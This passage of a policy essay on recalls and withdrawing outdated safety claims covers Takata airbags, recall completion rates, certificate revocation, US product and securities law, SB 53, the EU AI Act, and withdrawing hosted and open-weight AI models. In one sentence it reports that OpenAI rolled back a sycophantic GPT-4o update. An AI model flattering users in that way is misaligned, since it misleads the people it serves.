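Authority to act was split. Honda could recall its own cars, but it depended on Takata to identify the suspect inflators. Takata gave carmakers false test data from 2000 to 2015, even after people had died, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Takata Corporation Pleads Guilty, Sentenced to Pay $1 Billion in Criminal Penalties*. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry in November 2009, but only into whether Honda's recalls had been prompt and wide enough. It closed the inquiry six months later, citing insufficient information, and didn't open a formal investigation of the ruptures until June 2014.

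Because humidity seemed to play a part, NHTSA first asked carmakers to collect inflators from places such as Florida and Puerto Rico. That August an inflator burst in North Carolina, outside the humid region. In November NHTSA demanded a national recall of driver-side inflators. Takata refused, saying the evidence didn't support one, but agreed to it five and a half months later.

Telling owners was hard too, partly because of poor records. In April 2011 Honda recalled 833,277 US cars to find about 2,400 suspect replacement inflators, because it didn't know which cars had them. When NHTSA announced Takata's admission in May 2015, its online lookup tool did not yet list the newly recalled vehicles.

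Many owners who could have had a free repair never got one. In January 2015 a driver in Houston died in a 2002 Accord that Honda had recalled in 2011. Honda's first three recalls were only 63% to 65% complete in November 2014, four to six years after they began, according to the *Takata Recall List* (2014).

Carmakers got many more vehicles repaired when they worked harder to reach owners. By the time of NHTSA's *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls*, 14 of them had tried going door to door in hot, humid areas, and 11 offered repairs at the owner's home. NHTSA reported that the repair rate for 2006 Ford Rangers under a "do not drive" warning rose from 6% to 82% between January and October 2018. Even so, according to NHTSA, someone later died in a 2006 Ranger under such a warning.

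The cars left at the end of a recall can be the most dangerous. NHTSA's *Honda Upgrades Takata Alpha Recall to “Do Not Drive” Warning* covered 8,200 vehicles, 20 to 22 years old, whose airbags had a 50% risk of rupturing. By February 2026, the official US count was 28 deaths and at least 400 reported injuries (NHTSA's *FCA Issues “Do Not Drive” Warning for All Vehicles*). Carfax, which sells vehicle histories, estimated that more than 5 million vehicles still had the defective airbags (Digital Dealer's *225,000 More Vehicles Receive “Do Not Drive” Warning for Takata Airbags* (2026)).

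Takata's assurances to carmakers were fraudulent, so they never had valid support. But the propellant also deteriorated with age, heat and moisture, so many inflators were probably safe when new and became dangerous years later. Drivers could therefore infer very little about a twenty-year-old airbag from the safe performance of a ten-year-old one.

### How many recalled products get fixed

Takata was an extreme case, but ordinary recalls also leave many defective products in use. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) found that 61% of the vehicles that major manufacturers recalled between 2010 and 2022 had received the remedy by the fifth quarterly report, more than a year after it became available. The yearly figure ranged from 52% in 2015 to 69% in 2022.

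That figure may make the manufacturers look better than they should. They supply the numbers, which NHTSA can't verify, and the calculation leaves out vehicles they report as scrapped, stolen, exported or otherwise unavailable.

Recall completion rates tend to be lower when the cars are old or the remedy is late. Older cars have often changed hands and are seldom taken to a dealer. In recalls where the oldest car was no more than three years old, 84% got the remedy. The rate was about 80% when a remedy was ready within 60 days, compared with about 50% when it took a year. Some of that gap may reflect the kind of fault, but an owner who has already called a dealer and found no remedy available has less reason to call again.

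For other consumer products, the overall correction rate overstates how well recalls reach consumers. Williams (2018), in *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report*, gives a rate of 65% across 865 closed cases at the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). But this includes goods still with manufacturers, distributors and shops, which are easy to retrieve. Slides from the same workshop put the rate among consumers at about 6%. For example, a company that recalls 1,000 heaters, 630 of them unsold, could report 65% after retrieving every unsold heater but only 22 of the 370 in people's homes.

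The share of consumers who stop using a recalled product is probably higher than 6%. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* points out that someone who hears that a cheap toy is dangerous may just throw it away, which ends the danger but doesn't count as a correction. The same audit found that a quarter of firms had filed fewer than half of their required monthly progress reports. When a campaign group asked for data on 96 recalls of children's products from 2022, it received only 34 reports with enough information to use (Kids In Danger, *Recall Reality Report*, 2024).

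Contacting buyers directly works best, Williams reports, but a company can do that only if it knows who they are.

### When browsers ignored revoked certificates

Computers are better than people at reading their mail, so we might expect software to handle withdrawal well. Website certificates suggest otherwise.

A certificate authority can revoke a certificate before it expires, for instance if someone has stolen the site's private key. Browsers originally checked revocation lists, which give the serial numbers of revoked certificates. These lists can grow quickly. After the Heartbleed flaw exposed servers' keys in April 2014, mass revocations increased one authority's list from about 22 kilobytes to nearly 5 megabytes. A later method, the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), let the browser check a single certificate with the authority while opening the site. This required less data,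 but it slowed connections and revealed to the authority which sites people visited.

If no answer came, browsers usually accepted the certificate anyway, a policy known as soft-fail. An authority's server might be down, or a hotel's Wi-Fi might block the check until the guest had signed in, so refusing every such connection would have locked people out of legitimate sites. But in 2012 Adam Langley, a Google engineer, compared soft-fail to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", because someone using a stolen certificate generally has to intercept the victim's connection and can then block the check as well.

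In *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (2015), Yabing Liu and colleagues found that about 8% of the certificates websites were serving had been revoked. They also tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system. Many often didn't check whether a certificate had been revoked, and the mobile browsers never did.

Browser makers have since changed how browsers check for revoked certificates. Chrome stopped making routine online checks in 2012, and Google began sending it a short list of important revocations instead. Firefox now downloads a compressed record of revocations and checks it on the user's machine. Let's Encrypt closed its OCSP service in August 2025. Shorter certificate lifetimes also limit the damage when a browser misses a revocation.

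A recall website has the same weakness as soft-fail, because owners have to think of checking it and may take silence to mean the product is safe. A company can instead warn people when they use the product, or let the product work only while it keeps receiving recent confirmation that the safety claim holds. Osprey's developer, for example, could send the shop a signed message each morning confirming that January's claim still held, and the shop's software could switch off refunds if none arrived. Some mornings the message would fail to arrive even though the claim still held, and refunds would be late. Such interruptions seem acceptable for a refund tool, but not for software that an ambulance service may need at any hour.

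### Duties to warn and to recall

Under US law, sellers have a much broader duty to warn about products than to recall them. The standard summary is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow it but don't have to, and states differ on duties after a sale.

Under section 10, a seller is liable for failing to warn after a sale if a reasonable person in its position would have warned. That is so when four conditions hold:

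1. The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
2. The seller can identify the people who need the warning and can reasonably assume they don't know of the risk.
3. The warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

The duty in section 10 can arise even if the product wasn't defective when the seller sold it, so the section is unusually well suited to safety claims that are out of date.

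Section 11 is much narrower. It makes a seller liable for failing to recall a product only if the seller fails to act with reasonable care after a government order under a statute or regulation specifically requires the recall, or after the seller voluntarily starts one. The Institute worried that improving safety would become ruinously expensive if every improvement obliged a company to retrieve its older products. Awkwardly, a company that starts a recall and botches it can be liable under section 11, while a company without a recall order that never starts one can't be. The second company can still be liable for a defect that existed at the time of sale.

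Regulators fill part of the gap. Carmakers must notify owners of a safety defect within 60 days of reporting it to NHTSA and must offer a free remedy. For other consumer goods, CPSC first seeks a voluntary recall and, if the company refuses, can warn the public or pursue a mandatory recall, according to the agency's *Performance Budget Request to Congress* (2025).

How far this applies to AI is unsettled, because product liability law developed around physical goods. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot app to proceed. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, expressly covers software. Manufacturers can also be liable under the directive for failing to supply a safety update within their control.

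If section 10 applies, a company that hosts a model will find it hard to argue that a warning was impractical, since it has an account for every paying customer.

### Must a company update a statement that was true?

Duties to warn concern a product's dangers. Securities law has a separate dispute over whether a company must update a statement to investors that was true when made. Two appeals court decisions show the disagreement, although the company won in each case.

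In November 1978 Polaroid told shareholders that its instant home-movie system, Polavision, was costing much more than it earned. The company cut production without announcing it, and people who had bought shares before the worse news came out sued. A jury sided with them. In *Backman v. Polaroid* (1990), the full First Circuit reversed the verdict because the original statement had been accurate and remained so. But the court said that, in special circumstances, a company might have to say more if the facts changed after it made a statement with a clear forward-looking meaning that people could be expected to rely on.

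In *Gallagher v. Abbott Laboratories* (2001), investors argued that Abbott should have amended its annual report after the Food and Drug Administration sent it a warning letter about quality control. The letter came eight days after Abbott filed the report in March 1999, and Abbott later paid a $100 million penalty. The Seventh Circuit rejected the investors' argument because the report was correct when filed, and the duty to correct covers only statements that were wrong when made. US law requires companies to disclose information at set intervals, and between them companies are "entitled to keep silent" unless a specific rule requires them to speak.

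Most safety claims about AI would be hard to challenge under either decision. "The build of 12 January passed our tests" stays true because it describes a past event. "We will pause training if our safeguards are not ready" is about the future, so an investor would have a better argument under *Backman* if the company quietly abandoned it. Such arguments now have practical use, since Anthropic went public in November 2026, as Hiscott and Hendrycks reported. But they protect only people who bought shares, so a user who typed their medical history into a chatbot could not rely on them.

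California's SB 53 comes closer to protecting the public. It forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage that risk. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers. Because the law prohibits making a statement, repeating an outdated claim in a new brochure looks riskier than leaving an old page online. The law doesn't clearly settle whether leaving the page up is a violation. It also wouldn't help with Osprey, because false refunds are far from catastrophic.

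The European Commission has more direct power. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where necessary, and it can fine a developer that doesn't comply. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" and accept binding commitments instead.

### Withdrawing a hosted model

A company that runs a model on its own servers can do something no carmaker could do with an airbag. When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update, it replaced the model for everyone within days, and users didn't have to do anything. How well this works depends on where the model is running:

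| | Who can withdraw it | How people find out | How use ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted chatbot | The developer | A notice, perhaps afterwards | The developer swaps the model |
| Hosted model inside other companies' products | The developer, or each customer for its own product | The developer tells customers, who may not tell their users | The developer shuts it off, or customers move |
| Open-weight model | Nobody, for all copies | Public warnings | Each user decides |

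A rollback also brings back the old version's faults. If Osprey's March build had fixed a privacy leak, returning to January's build in October would reopen it. January's evidence also would not cover jailbreaks that had appeared since. The developer would have to check the old claim before relying on it again.

Retiring a model is harder when people have built on it. Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. That is sensible when the only reason is that a better one exists, but it would keep a dangerous model in use for at least 60 more days. A developer's contracts could promise long notice for ordinary retirements but let the developer restrict a risky function immediately when there is a safety problem. In October, Osprey's developer might need to disable only refunds, while the model kept answering questions about parcels.

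Customers have to prepare too. A shop that has dismissed everyone who knew how to process a refund by hand will press the developer to keep the model running.

Users may also object to losing a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying users. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI hadn't presented the first removal as a safety recall, so we can't tell how people would have reacted to one. But some users were deeply attached to the model, and a developer withdrawing a harmful companion chatbot should expect many of the people at risk to want it back.

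### Correcting the record

After a developer withdraws a model, the claims people have read about it remain in circulation. People share downloaded copies of the system card, and other documents quote it. A corrected version on the developer's website reaches only people who return to the site.

Science has the same problem with retracted papers. *Continued post-retraction citation of a fraudulent clinical trial report* (Schneider, Ye and colleagues, 2020) tracks citations of a trial report that a journal retracted in 2008 for falsified data. Of the 112 later citations whose context the researchers could examine, 107 didn't mention the retraction. The study covers a single paper, chosen because people kept citing it, so the rate for retracted papers in general may be lower.

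A change log, like the one OpenAI keeps for GPT-6 Astra, is a good start. It would help more if each entry named the claim that no longer holds, the date when support for that claim lapsed and the versions affected, and if the developer sent it to customers. The shop's manager can't tell from "Updated safety section" whether to switch off refunds.

Reports to governments don't fill this gap. SB 53 sets reporting deadlines, and the European code asks for a first report of a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. These reports help regulators see patterns that no single customer could. But California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the state's summaries, due yearly from 2027, will be anonymized, so a shop could keep using the affected model without learning of the incident. One reason for secrecy is that a detailed report might teach attackers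 the method, but telling affected customers which function to switch off in a short notice would usually reveal much less.

### What can be done about open weights

The developer of an open-weight model can detect and announce a problem, but can't recall the copies and often doesn't know who has them.

Deleting an open model achieves little if other people have already copied it, as happened with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found images of child sexual abuse in the public dataset used to train such models. They recommended that people stop distributing models based on version 1.5 where feasible, unless those models had safety measures. Runway, which had published the main copy on Hugging Face, deleted it in August 2024 without a public explanation, but anyone could still download the other copies.

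A developer can still stop distributing the model, ask Hugging Face and cloud companies to remove it or attach a warning, and publish a safer replacement. Most people use whatever is easiest to find, so these steps probably reduce casual use a good deal, but they will do little to stop a determined attacker. Hosts can block files by their hashes, although changing a single parameter produces a new hash. Regulators can act against businesses that offer services based on the model. If the model helps attackers exploit a particular flaw, fixing that flaw protects against every copy of the model.

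The best opportunity comes before the weights are released. A developer can offer a model only through its own servers for some months, watch what people manage to do with it, and then decide whether to publish the weights. This delays the benefits of openness. People who run their own copy can study it freely, and nobody can change or remove it without their consent. The shop's trouble with the silent March update could not have happened with an open model on its own server. But this protection also blocks changes that are wanted, so a developer should publish weights only if it would be content for the worst-behaved user to have them permanently.

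### Does punishment teach companies to keep quiet?

If withdrawing a claim brings lawsuits, lost sales and bad headlines, a company may prefer not to. The objection is a strong one, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a company has found a fault. Disclosing it costs D. Staying silent costs S if someone finds out, which happens with probability P. A company that cares only about money will disclose when

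D < P × S

If disclosure costs $2 million and the chance of discovery is 10%, the cost of being caught must exceed $20 million for disclosure to be cheaper on average than concealment. Each extra dollar of punishment for honest disclosure raises that threshold by $10.

So the reason for the penalty matters a great deal. In January 2015 NHTSA fined Honda $70 million for failing to report deaths, injuries and warranty claims, after the company admitted leaving out 1,729 claims of death or injury. The fine made silence more expensive without making recalls more expensive. CPSC (2026) lists the first criminal sentences for executives under the product safety act among its recent achievements. Such sentences may give an executive who has already waited too long even more reason to keep quiet, so confessing late should still bring a much lighter penalty than being found out.

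The law can also make disclosure less risky. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence prevents plaintiffs from using a later repair or improvement to prove that a company had been negligent or its product defective. CPSC's Fast-Track program lets eligible companies recall a product quickly without the agency deciding whether the product was a substantial hazard. In aviation, pilots who report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though not for accidents or crimes.

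AI regulators could copy these arrangements. A developer that promptly withdrew a claim made in good faith and told its customers might not be fined for it, though it would still have to compensate people it had harmed. Before treating a correction as a scandal, customers and journalists could ask how long the company had known the claim was wrong. HAWK's designers lost a candidate standard when they withdrew it, but defending it would have damaged their credibility far more.

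None of this helps if a company avoids looking for faults. A penalty for hiding known faults can even encourage that, since a developer that runs no tests has no known faults to hide. Section 10 partly addresses this by covering risks that a seller reasonably should have known about. For the rest, someone outside the company has to be able to examine the product. NHTSA could have done this with Takata's inflators in 2009, but it asked about Honda's paperwork and not the inflators.
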